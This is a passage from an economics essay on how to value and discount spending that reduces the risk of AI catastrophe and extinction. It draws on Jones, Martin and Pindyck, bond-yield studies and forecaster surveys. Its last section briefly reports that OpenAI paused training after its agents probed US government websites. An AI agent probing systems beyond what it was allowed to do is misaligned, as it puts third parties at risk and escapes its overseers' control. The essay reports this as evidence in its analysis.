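Other extinction risks make preventing extinction from AI less valuable, because surviving AI is worth less to people who expect a nuclear war to kill them soon afterwards. The threat of a second loss of consumption, by contrast, makes averting the first one more valuable. Jones includes the other extinction risks in the discount factor of his spending model.

### The value of a year of life

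Suppose a person who consumes c can give up x units of consumption to raise their chance of living another year by a small amount p. Giving up x costs them x × u′(c) of wellbeing, where u′ is marginal utility. If being dead has a wellbeing of zero, the better chance of living adds p × u(c). The most they would pay is therefore p × u(c) / u′(c), and the value of a year of life, measured in consumption, is

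u(c) / u′(c)

With γ = 2, the usual formula for wellbeing is −1/c, which is negative at every level of consumption. People would then prefer death to life, so Jones adds a constant. He chooses it to match his value of six times consumption for a year of life today, which comes from spreading $10 million over 40 remaining years. If consumption today is 1, the constant is 7:

u(c) = 7 − 1/c

Marginal utility is 1/c², so a year of life is worth 7c² − c units of consumption. That is 6 today, 14.25 when consumption is 1.5, and 246 when it is 6. A sixfold rise in consumption therefore raises the value of a year 41-fold. Wellbeing rises only from 6 to about 6.8, but giving up a unit of consumption matters far less to rich people, so they will give up many more units for another year.

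For any γ, marginal utility is c^(−γ), so the value of a year is u(c) × c^γ. A 1 percent rise in consumption raises c^γ by γ percent and u(c) by 1 percent divided by the ratio of the value of a year to consumption. That ratio is 6 today, so the beta of a life-year is γ + 1/6. When γ is 2, the beta is 2.17 today and falls towards 2 as people get richer.

### Why the growth terms cancel

One unit of consumption in year t is worth e^(−δt) × u′(c_t) / u′(c_0) today, where c_0 is consumption today and c_t is consumption in year t. Multiplying this by the value of a year of life in year t gives

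e^(−δt) × [u′(c_t) / u′(c_0)] × [u(c_t) / u′(c_t)] = e^(−δt) × u(c_t) / u′(c_0)

Growth lowers future marginal utility, which makes people willing to pay more for a year of life but makes each unit they would pay worth less in the same proportion. These effects cancel, leaving only δ and the wellbeing of the year itself. When γ is 2, that wellbeing can rise only from 6 to 7, however fast the economy grows.

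Uncertainty about growth cancels out too. If beta is γ and growth is normally distributed, the risk-adjusted rate in the standard model is δ + γμ + ½γ²σ² and the expected benefit grows at γμ + ½γ²σ², so the difference is δ. Prest found that uncertainty about growth leaves a project's value unchanged only when beta equals γ, which is almost exactly the case for saving lives.

An economist can therefore value a future life-year in two ways. One is to estimate the large amount people will be willing to pay for it at the time and discount that at a high rate that includes growth and risk. The other is to take what people would pay for a life-year today and discount it only at δ. The table applies both methods to a year of life 35 years from now, assuming δ is zero and consumption is certain to double, and then shows the result of mixing them.

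| Value placed on the year | Discount rate | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| 26, what people will pay then | 4% | 6.5 |
| 6, what people pay now | 0% | 6 |
| 6, what people pay now | 4% | 1.5 |
| 26, what people will pay then | 0% | 26 |

The two consistent methods differ by 0.5 because a year at twice the consumption is slightly more pleasant. The mistake in the third row is easy to make because it combines a familiar value of life with a familiar discount rate. The result is less than a quarter of the correct value of prevention, and at a rate of 7 percent it would be about 0.6. The fourth row contains the opposite mistake.

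If an analyst takes the risk premium from the stock market, future marginal utility will not cancel. With a risk-free rate of 1.6 percent, a premium of 4.8 points and a beta of 2, the discount rate is 11.2 percent. At historical growth and volatility, the expected value of a life-year grows at only about 4.3 percent a year, so the net discount rate on life-years is 6.9 percent instead of δ. This gap is another result of the equity premium puzzle. Future marginal utility cancels under any pattern of growth, including one with rare disasters, but only if the analyst uses the same γ and the same possible futures to price assets and to value lives. Discounting life-years directly at δ avoids the problem.

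### The example with extinction

Now let the catastrophe in the two-path example kill everyone, keep the other assumptions, and suppose that one year of life per person is at stake. The wellbeing that mitigation saves is

Slow growth: 0.01 × 0.1 × (7 − 1/1.5) = 0.0063

Fast growth: 0.10 × 0.1 × (7 − 1/6) = 0.0683

Weighted by the 70 and 30 percent chances of slow and fast growth, this comes to 0.0249. Since a unit of wellbeing is worth one unit of today's consumption, the value today is also 0.0249, or about $1,250 for someone who consumes $50,000 a year, compared with about $21 for mitigation against the survivable catastrophe. For a person with 40 years to live after year 20, the value is about 40 times as large, or roughly a whole year's consumption.

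Valuing the benefit in goods gives the same answer but takes more steps. A year of life is worth 14.25 with slow growth and 246 with fast growth, so the expected benefit in year 20 is about 0.748. Discounting 0.748 to 0.0249 over 20 years requires a rate of 17 percent, higher than the 13.1 percent for the survivable catastrophe. The value of prevention in goods has a beta of about 3.7 because both the danger and the value of a year of life rise with consumption.

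The simpler method multiplies the expected number of life-years saved by today's value of a life-year. Mitigation saves 0.7 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.01, or 0.0037 life-years per person, which are worth 0.0222 at six units each. This result is 11 percent below the exact answer because the method leaves out the slightly better lives of richer people.

| Method | Value today |
|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 0.0249 |
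| Future value of a year, discounted at 17% | 0.0249 |
| Today's value of a year, discounted at δ = 0 | 0.0222 |
| Today's value of a year, discounted at 1% | 0.0182 |
| Today's value of a year, discounted at 7% | 0.0055 |
| Today's value of a year, discounted at 17% | 0.0007 |

Applying the 17 percent rate to life-years at today's value, as in the last row, makes prevention look about 34 times less valuable than it is, even though that rate is right for the goods value of prevention in this example. Both market rates are also too high for life-years at today's value when δ is zero. The exact value falls to 0.0204 if δ is 1 percent and to 0.0137 if δ is 3 percent.

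The link between catastrophe risk and growth largely determines the value of mitigation when people survive, but it hardly matters for extinction. If the average chance of catastrophe stays at 3.7 percent but is the same on both growth paths, mitigation against the survivable catastrophe doubles in value because more of the benefit goes to poorer people, while mitigation against extinction loses only 4 percent of its value. An economist who accepts a γ of 2 therefore needs a good estimate of the average chance of extinction, but does not need to know whether the risk is mostly in rich or poor futures.

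### When γ is 1 or lower

When γ is 1, wellbeing is 6 + ln c, and when γ is 0.5, it is 4 + 2√c. Both constants keep a year of life today worth six times consumption. Future marginal utility still cancels, but wellbeing no longer has an upper limit, so a year of life in a very rich future is worth much more than a year today.

| γ | Value of a year when consumption is 6 (today = 6) | Implied rate on goods value | Value of prevention today |
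|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22 | 4.1% | 0.0312 |
| 1 | 47 | 8.3% | 0.0279 |
| 2 | 246 | 17.0% | 0.0249 |
| 3 | 1,401 | 25.9% | 0.0239 |

The implied rate on goods ranges from 4 to 26 percent, but the value of prevention changes by less than a third. Much faster or longer growth would widen that difference. If life-years are counted at today's value, the correct discount rate is δ minus the growth rate of wellbeing. With γ = 2 and 2 percent growth, wellbeing grows by about 0.3 percent a year at first and then levels off. With γ = 0.5, it eventually grows half as fast as consumption, so 10 percent growth would raise wellbeing by almost 5 percent a year and could make the rate negative even if δ is 3 percent.

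Low values of γ therefore raise the value of survival, but also the value of the growth that AI might bring. If γ is 1 or less, wellbeing has no upper limit, and Jones finds that infinite consumption then justifies any risk short of certain extinction. He calls this result unappealing and notes that many economists prefer a γ above 1. The lack of an upper limit also explains why the acceptable risks in *The Economics of p(doom)* are so much higher when γ is 1 than when it is 1.5.

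### Catastrophes that kill some people

Many catastrophes would kill part of the population and leave the rest alive. Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, compare disasters that reduce everyone's consumption with disasters, such as pandemics, that kill a random share of people and leave the survivors' consumption unchanged. They express each death as an equivalent loss of consumption. If a life is worth s times lifetime consumption, the loss of wellbeing from a death is the same as the loss from a fall in that person's consumption to a fraction

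[1 + s(γ − 1)]^(1/(1 − γ))

of its previous level. Estimates of s run from 3 to 10, and Martin and Pindyck use 7. With γ = 2, a death is then as bad as losing 87.5 percent of consumption. A pandemic that kills 5 percent of people, roughly the toll of the 1918 flu, is as bad as a 26 percent fall in everyone's consumption, and one that kills 10 percent is as bad as a 41 percent fall.

They then ask what share of consumption people would give up forever to remove each threat. In their more cautious calibration, γ is 3 and δ is 5 percent. Pandemics have a 2 percent chance each year and kill 4 percent of people on average, while economic disasters have about an 8 percent chance and destroy 12 percent of consumption on average. People would give up about 10 percent of consumption to end the pandemics and 23 percent to end the economic disasters. Each threat also increases what people would give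 up to remove the other. Without economic disasters, they would give up about 40 percent less to end pandemics. An AI catastrophe that killed many people and impoverished the survivors would combine both kinds of loss.

The method does not extend to extinction. If the share killed is 100 percent, the formula implies that extinction is as bad as an 87.5 percent fall in everyone's consumption, which few people would believe. Martin and Pindyck mean the value of a life to apply to events in which each person has a small chance of dying. They also let the wellbeing of the dead depend on consumption, partly because people leave money to their children or governments redistribute it, which cannot happen if nobody survives.

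### How fast the value of life rises with income

Martin and Pindyck assume that a life is worth a fixed multiple of consumption, which gives the value of a life a beta of 1 rather than γ, so the growth terms do not fully cancel. They cite a 2003 review by the economists Kip Viscusi and Joseph Aldy that suggests an even lower beta. It found that the value of a life rises by only 0.5 to 0.6 percent for each 1 percent rise in income. The table shows the rate that would apply to life-years at today's value, with γ = 2 and δ = 0.

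| Source of the value of life | Beta of a life-year | Rate with 2% growth | Rate with 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, with γ = 2 | about 2 | about 0% | about 0% |
| Martin and Pindyck, fixed multiple of consumption | 1 | 2% | 10% |
| Estimates in the 2003 review | 0.5 to 0.6 | 2.8% to 3% | 14% to 15% |

The most serious challenge to discounting life-years at δ alone is probably that the value of a year of life may rise in proportion to consumption. If a year of life were always worth six times consumption, prevention in the two-path example would be worth 0.0058 today instead of 0.0249. The supposedly mistaken calculation with a 7 percent rate also gives about 0.0058.

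But with γ = 2, a fixed multiple implies that the wellbeing at stake in a year of life is 6/c, which is 6 for a person today and 1 for a person who consumes six times as much. Losing a year would then harm the richer person only a sixth as much. Better food, health and leisure should make a year of life at least as good, so the assumption is hard to accept for large changes in consumption, even if it describes small differences between people today.

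The low estimates may also point to a lower γ. According to Martin and Pindyck, Louis Kaplow showed in 2005 that such estimates are inconsistent with a γ above 1. In Jones's formula, a beta of 0.55 implies a γ of about 0.4. With that γ, a future dollar also loses less value as people get richer, so the growth terms cancel again. They fail to cancel only when an economist takes γ from saving or financial markets and the value of life from studies of risky jobs. Economists have no agreed way to reconcile the two, but someone who trusts both sets of data has a reason to discount life-years at more than δ.

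### Objections to pricing extinction this way

Jones sets the wellbeing of being dead at zero and agrees that this number is arbitrary. The choice does not affect the answer, because only the gap in wellbeing between life and death matters. If he set death at 100, he would have to set the constant at 107 to match what people pay for safety today, and the gap would still be 6.

The size of the gap matters, and estimates of it are uncertain. Prevention in the example is worth 0.0138 if a year of life today is worth three times consumption instead of six, and 0.0397 if it is worth ten times. The implied rate on the goods value is about 17 percent in every case. An economist who is unsure how much people value their lives should therefore vary the size of the benefit and keep the discount rate fixed.

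Critics can also object that the calculation counts only people alive when the catastrophe strikes, although many people care about their descendants and humanity's future. Jones points out that his 2023 model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction the same as an event that kills 10 percent of people, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people think extinction is worse. Counting only present people gives a lower bound on how much spending is justified, and Jones argues that even this selfish view justifies much more than is spent today. In his simulations, spending nothing is best in a third of runs. That share falls to 15 percent with modest concern for a future generation as large as the present one.

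Going beyond a lower bound is harder, because the value of an additional person depends on the constant in the wellbeing formula. Martin and Pindyck show that with γ above 1 and no constant, faster population growth lowers total welfare, and that a large enough constant reverses this. They say no observable data can determine the constant. An economist who decides to count future people would still discount their life-years at δ.

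Estimates of the value of a life also come from small risks, such as a slightly more dangerous job, while extinction would kill everyone. Martin and Pindyck calculate that multiplying the value of a life US agencies use by the US population gives about $3,000 trillion. That is nearly four times the present value of the country's output over the next 40 years, and more than people could pay. Martin and Pindyck also cite a study by Hugonnier, Pelgrin and St-Amour that puts the value of a life at $8.4 million for small risks but finds that people would pay only $447,000 to avoid certain death.

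The objection is strong against a price for certain extinction but weaker against one for small changes in its probability. In the two-path example, mitigation lowers each person's chance of dying by 0.37 percentage points, which is still larger than the risks in most studies. An economist should also account for people having less left to live on when they pay a lot. Jones does this in his spending model. Without that effect, his equation would give a best level of spending of about 21 percent of GDP instead of 15.8 percent.

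The response to Covid-19 offers a rough check on the value of life used for larger risks. Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP to reduce a mortality risk of 0.3 percent. If that had removed the whole risk, the price would be about 13 years of average income per life, far below the 180 years of consumption in his default calibration. The comparison is loose because the country might have been willing to spend more than 4 percent, and most of the people at risk were old. But it suggests that economists should also test much lower values of life.

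Martin and Pindyck run that test for pandemics. When they cut s from 7 to 2 or 3, people are still willing to give up 4 to 9 percent of consumption, or $0.5 to $1.3 trillion a year for the United States in 2018. The budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that year was about $8 billion.

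## Evidence on whether AI risk rises with consumption

The sign of the mitigation beta depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is if AI makes people much richer, relative to how likely it is if AI does not. In the two-path example, beta turned negative only when fast growth was less than about two-thirds as dangerous as slow growth. Nobody can measure that ratio because no such AI catastrophe has happened, so economists have to look for indirect evidence in what investors pay, what forecasters believe and what AI developers do when their systems become more dangerous.

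### Bond yields around model releases

Investors who expect AI to transform the economy should trade on that belief even in assets unrelated to AI. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) look for signs of this in US government bonds. Their July 2026 revision uses 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They track yields on ordinary and inflation-linked Treasury bonds from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after. To judge whether a movement is unusual, they repeat the calculation 5,000 times with random trading days from the same years.

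Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities around AI model releases, and the fall lasted about six weeks. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, possibly because some outside experts already had access to the models. Movements this large occur around random dates about 4 percent of the time when measured over 15 days on either side of the date, and 13 percent of the time over 30 days on either side.

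Andrews and Farboodi then divide the releases by whether forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, moved their median date for general AI closer (17 releases) or further away (13 releases). Yields fell mostly around the 17 releases that suggested faster progress. A fall that large occurs around random dates less than 1 percent of the time over the shorter window and 4 percent of the time over the longer one. Yields did not rise around the 13 disappointing releases.

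Standard theory predicts the opposite, because faster growth and fear of extinction both raise the safe rate. With γ = 2, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release must have lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme event, such as extinction or an economy so abundant that savings no longer matter, by 0.098 percentage points. Over 30 releases, the totals would be 1.5 and 2.9 percentage points. They concede that these numbers may seem surprisingly large, and they also consider other models.

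Fear of a survivable catastrophe could explain the same fall in yields. If people lose 30 percent of their consumption and γ is 2, an extra unit of consumption becomes worth about twice as much to them, so they want savings in case it happens. A rise of about 0.09 percentage points in the yearly chance of such a catastrophe would lower yields by as much as the average release did. The fall is consistent with investors thinking either that extinction has become less likely or that AI has become more likely to impoverish them.

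Bond prices can partly separate the two explanations. An ordinary bond and an inflation-linked bond that mature on the same day would both be worthless after an extinction, so a change in the probability of extinction should change both prices by the same proportion. Andrews and Farboodi find that the ratio of the two prices also changed at maturities of nine years or more, so a lower chance of extinction cannot be the whole explanation.

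Several other explanations for the fall in rates don't require a change in AI risk. In Ricardo Caballero's model, AI enriches wealthy households, who save most of their gains and push rates down. Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, question whether the fall means that investors expect slower growth, because faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi find little support for this in the price of insurance against a US default, which showed no strong pattern around the releases.

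The result is also fragile. One release came four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023. Andrews and Farboodi still find a fall when they drop any two or three dates, but for some combinations it is no longer statistically significant. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), by Daniel Björkegren, adds open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Yields rose by roughly 0.1 points around the median open-weight release, and with these releases included, the cumulative effect of AI releases is hard to distinguish from zero.

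The yield evidence gives some reason to think investors take transformative AI seriously, but almost no information about beta. A yield combines beliefs about growth, extinction and smaller disasters in one number, while beta depends on how those beliefs move together. If a release lowered both expected growth and expected danger, that would fit the growth channel, but the yield could look the same if only one had changed. Andrews and Farboodi assume in their calculations that growth and the arrival of an extreme event are independent. They doubt this assumption, since AI that raises growth more might also bring the event closer. Jones makes a similar judgment, but neither paper tests whether the two are linked.

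### What AI shares can and cannot show

Andrews and Farboodi find no clear response to the same releases in the S&P 500 or in the share price of Nvidia, which makes the chips that several of the labs use. The evidence that AI changes how companies' shares behave is better over longer periods.

Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Firms’ Systematic Risk*, measure how much US companies outside the technology sector invested in AI between 2010 and 2018 by counting workers with AI skills in a database of about 535 million résumés. They check the result against 180 million job advertisements. They then estimate each company's market beta, the percentage change in its share price that goes with a 1 percent change in the stock market.

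Companies that invested more in AI became more exposed to the market. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI investment, about 0.26 percentage points of a company's workforce, went with a 0.05 higher market beta. This effect is statistically significant but small compared with the average beta of 1.2 in 2010. Investment in robotics or other information technology had no such effect. The increase in beta was 0.08 on days when the market did better than usual and 0.04 on days when it did worse. Babina and colleagues conclude that AI gives companies options to expand, which are worth most when the economy is doing well.

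A companion paper, *Artificial Intelligence Makes Firm Operating Performance Less Volatile* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2025), finds that the sales, earnings and cash flows of companies that invested more in AI varied less than those of other companies. So the higher market beta seems to come from what investors expect AI to make possible later.

This supports one part of the growth channel, that the gains from AI come mostly in good times, but it does not show that the danger does too. A share pays its owner from a company's profits, while mitigation benefits society by preventing losses, and these returns can behave very differently.

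Consumption quadruples between the slow and fast paths of the earlier example. Suppose AI profits rise eightfold, so a claim on them has a beta of 1.5. If fast growth is ten times as dangerous as slow growth, the expected benefit of mitigation rises fortyfold and its beta is about 2.7 before allowing for the damage channel. If fast growth is a quarter as dangerous, the expected benefit is the same on both paths, so its beta is zero before allowing for the damage channel and negative afterward. Because profits are the same in both cases, the beta of AI shares cannot show which one holds.

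Shareholders also bear only part of the harm their company causes. Their losses as shareholders are limited to what they invested, even if a disaster costs the public far more than the company is worth. Market beta is also an imperfect substitute for the beta in r_f + βπ because it measures exposure to the stock market instead of consumption. The sample ends in 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released.

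### Whose consumption rises

The evidence so far does not distinguish total consumption from the typical household's. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen models a sudden leap, which he calls a singularity, in which total consumption rises by 50 percent but the typical household's falls by 25 percent. That household is also the typical investor in the model, so its consumption determines the value of public shares.

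A project that pays off only if the singularity happens therefore has a positive beta for the economy as a whole and a negative beta for the household. The table shows the size of this difference for a project with an expected payoff of 100 in ten years, assuming δ is zero and consumption changes only if the singularity happens.

| γ | Value today, household's consumption | Implied rate | Value today, total consumption | Implied rate |
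|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 133 | −2.9% | 67 | 4.1% |
| 2 | 178 | −5.8% | 44 | 8.1% |
| 4 | 316 | −11.5% | 20 | 16.2% |

In the last row, which uses Chen's own level of risk aversion (γ), the project is worth 16 times as much to the household as it would be to someone whose consumption followed the total.

Economists should base the discount rate on the consumption of whoever receives the benefit. A rule that stopped the household from losing its share would help people who had become poorer, so its benefits should be discounted at the low rate. Better security for data centres might mainly protect the owners of AI companies. If the household starts with 70 percent of consumption, as in one of Chen's examples, the owners' consumption more than triples in a singularity. When γ is 2, an extra unit of consumption is then worth only about a tenth as much to them as before.

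Government policy can also change the sign of beta. Chen adds a tax on the owners' consumption after a singularity, with part of the revenue lost before it reaches the household. With his main settings, a tax of about 20 percent returns the household to its old level of consumption, and a tax of 30 percent leaves it about 11 percent better off. The same project would then have a positive beta for everyone. An economist who uses total consumption in effect assumes that governments will share out the gains.

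Chen also uses the model to explain high prices for AI shares. AI companies' dividends grow faster than the economy in a singularity, so their shares partly insure the household against losing its share of consumption. If a singularity has a 1 percent chance of happening each year and never causes extinction, AI shares are worth 26.5 times their dividends and other shares 13.3 times. If one singularity in five ends in extinction, the multiples fall to 20.5 and 12.0. The gap between them narrows because the insurance is worth less when the household might not survive to collect it.

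The extinction result depends on the same logic that removes the damage channel when a catastrophe kills everyone, so it supports that argument but is not independent evidence for it. The model cannot test the growth channel because every singularity in it is the same size and has the same chance of causing extinction. High prices for AI shares are weak evidence that investors fear a singularity, since optimism about profits would also raise them.

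The paper needs more checking than most, because AI agents wrote everything after the preface from Chen's outline of about a page and a half. Chen corrected a handful of errors by hand and stopped the process before the draft had passed all his automated tests. He reports that one of the paper's three propositions, about when households would block AI development, is wrong as written and holds only without extinction risk. He also notes missing references and small mathematical errors in the treatment of extinction. The 25 percent fall is simple arithmetic, and solving the pricing equation step by step reproduces the multiples of 26.5 and 13.3. But with the same inputs, the paper's short formula for AI shares gives about 76 instead of 26.5, because it assumes that a singularity leaves the multiple unchanged. The table of multiples is therefore a better source than the formula.

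The idea behind Chen's model is older and has some data to support it. Gârleanu, Panageas and Kogan (2012), in *Displacement risk and asset returns*, argue that innovation raises competition, which cuts existing companies' profits and makes older workers' skills less valuable. Much of the gain goes to future innovators, and today's investors cannot buy a stake in companies that do not exist yet. Innovation can therefore make the economy richer while making existing investors and workers poorer, which they call displacement risk. In an earlier version, *The Demographics of Innovation and Asset Returns*, Panageas, Kogan and Garleanu (2009) explain that shares in companies that profit from innovation are valuable as a hedge against this risk. Chen replaces steady displacement with one sudden leap and adds the chance of extinction.

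Gârleanu and colleagues estimate the size of displacement risk from differences in consumption between generations of households. They find support for their model, which they also use to help explain the high equity premium. This is the only evidence in this section based on what people consumed. The results make it plausible that the typical person could lose from a technology that raises total consumption, but they come from ordinary innovation, so they cannot show whether a loss as large as 25 percent is likely.

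Displacement could also explain the puzzle in bond yields. Suppose γ = 2 and a model release raises the yearly chance of Chen's singularity by 0.13 percentage points. If the typical household determines the price of bonds, yields fall by about 0.1 points, close to the fall Andrews and Farboodi found. If total consumption determines the price, yields rise by about 0.07 points. Andrews and Farboodi discuss a similar model by Caleb Maresca, in which AI progress raises growth and lowers the safe rate. They do not think their data can show which explanation is right.

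### What forecasters believe

A survey could estimate the sign of beta more directly than any market price. It would ask each person how likely an AI catastrophe is if the economy grows at 2 percent a year, and how likely if it grows at 10 percent. No published survey appears to ask this or to report how the same people's forecasts of AI growth and AI catastrophe are correlated, though a thorough search might find one.

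Surveys do provide estimates of the average danger. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a 2023 survey of AI researchers on how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over the future. Among the 1,321 who answered that question, the median was 5 percent, but some much higher answers raised the mean to 16.2 percent. When organisers put a similar question to the audience of a public event at Harvard, the mean was 50.5 percent. People who come to such an event are probably more worried than most, and AI had also advanced since the 2023 survey.

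*The Economics of p(doom)* pairs growth with the chance of doom in scenarios that draw on experts' views. In one, which it links to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, the chance of doom is below 0.01 percent. But Growiec and Prettner chose the numbers to be roughly consistent with what those experts have said, so the pairs are illustrations, not forecasts.

Even if a survey did find that people who gave higher forecasts of fast growth also gave higher forecasts of catastrophe, this would not necessarily mean that they saw a link between the two. Suppose Ann thinks AI has an 80 percent chance of causing fast growth and a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, whether growth is fast or slow. Bob gives 10 percent and 2 percent, and also sees no link. A survey of the two would find a correlation because both of Ann's forecasts are higher than Bob's, even though neither of them thinks a catastrophe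 is more likely if growth is fast.

The correlation could still matter to an economist who doesn't know which of them is right. An economist who gives Ann and Bob equal weight would put the chance of catastrophe at 18 percent if growth is fast and about 5 percent if it is slow. Fast growth would be a sign that Ann understood AI better than Bob, and so a reason to take her fears seriously. The disagreement about how powerful AI will be would then produce a growth channel on its own.

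That reasoning fails if the worried forecasters are simply pessimistic. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) examines a forecasting exercise in which people who gave a higher chance of AI catastrophe also gave higher chances of disasters caused by biology or nuclear weapons. They were more worried even about a kind of catastrophe that seems unrelated to AI. Some of their concern therefore probably reflects general pessimism, which is little evidence of whether danger rises with growth. Asking each person about both growth rates would mostly avoid the problem, because a pessimist would give higher answers to both.

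Respondents' knowledge could also affect their answers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (2025) finds that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety ideas are also the least worried about catastrophe. A good survey would need to record this familiarity, since people who have thought hard about dangerous AI may also have thought more about how fast it could change the economy.

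### Warnings and pauses in 2026

OpenAI classifies its models by how much serious harm their abilities could enable. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyber capabilities. Its most capable public model was thus also the one it considered most dangerous in this respect, which is some evidence for the growth channel.

This is weak evidence, partly because the result is close to true by definition. The classification depends on what a model can do, so a more capable model tends to get a higher classification. The exponent k in the growth channel concerns the chance of an actual catastrophe after developers have added safeguards and restricted access, and it concerns large differences in consumption. One company's cyber classification is little evidence about either.

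OpenAI also held back. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that the company had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October after internal safety tests. If companies slow down when they see danger, the link between capability and catastrophe is weaker, so k would be lower than the classifications suggest.

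Pauses could also lower beta by making dangerous futures poorer than safe ones, even before any catastrophe happens. If alignment is hard, developers will see more alarming incidents, pause more often and deliver the benefits of AI more slowly than if it is easy.

None of this is good evidence for the wealth channel, in which richer societies buy more safety. OpenAI reacted to incidents and test results, and nothing suggests it did so because people had become richer. A delay of a few weeks or months would also have little effect on consumption 20 years from now. Pauses could change the sign of beta only if developers kept holding back for years, even though their competitors could go ahead.
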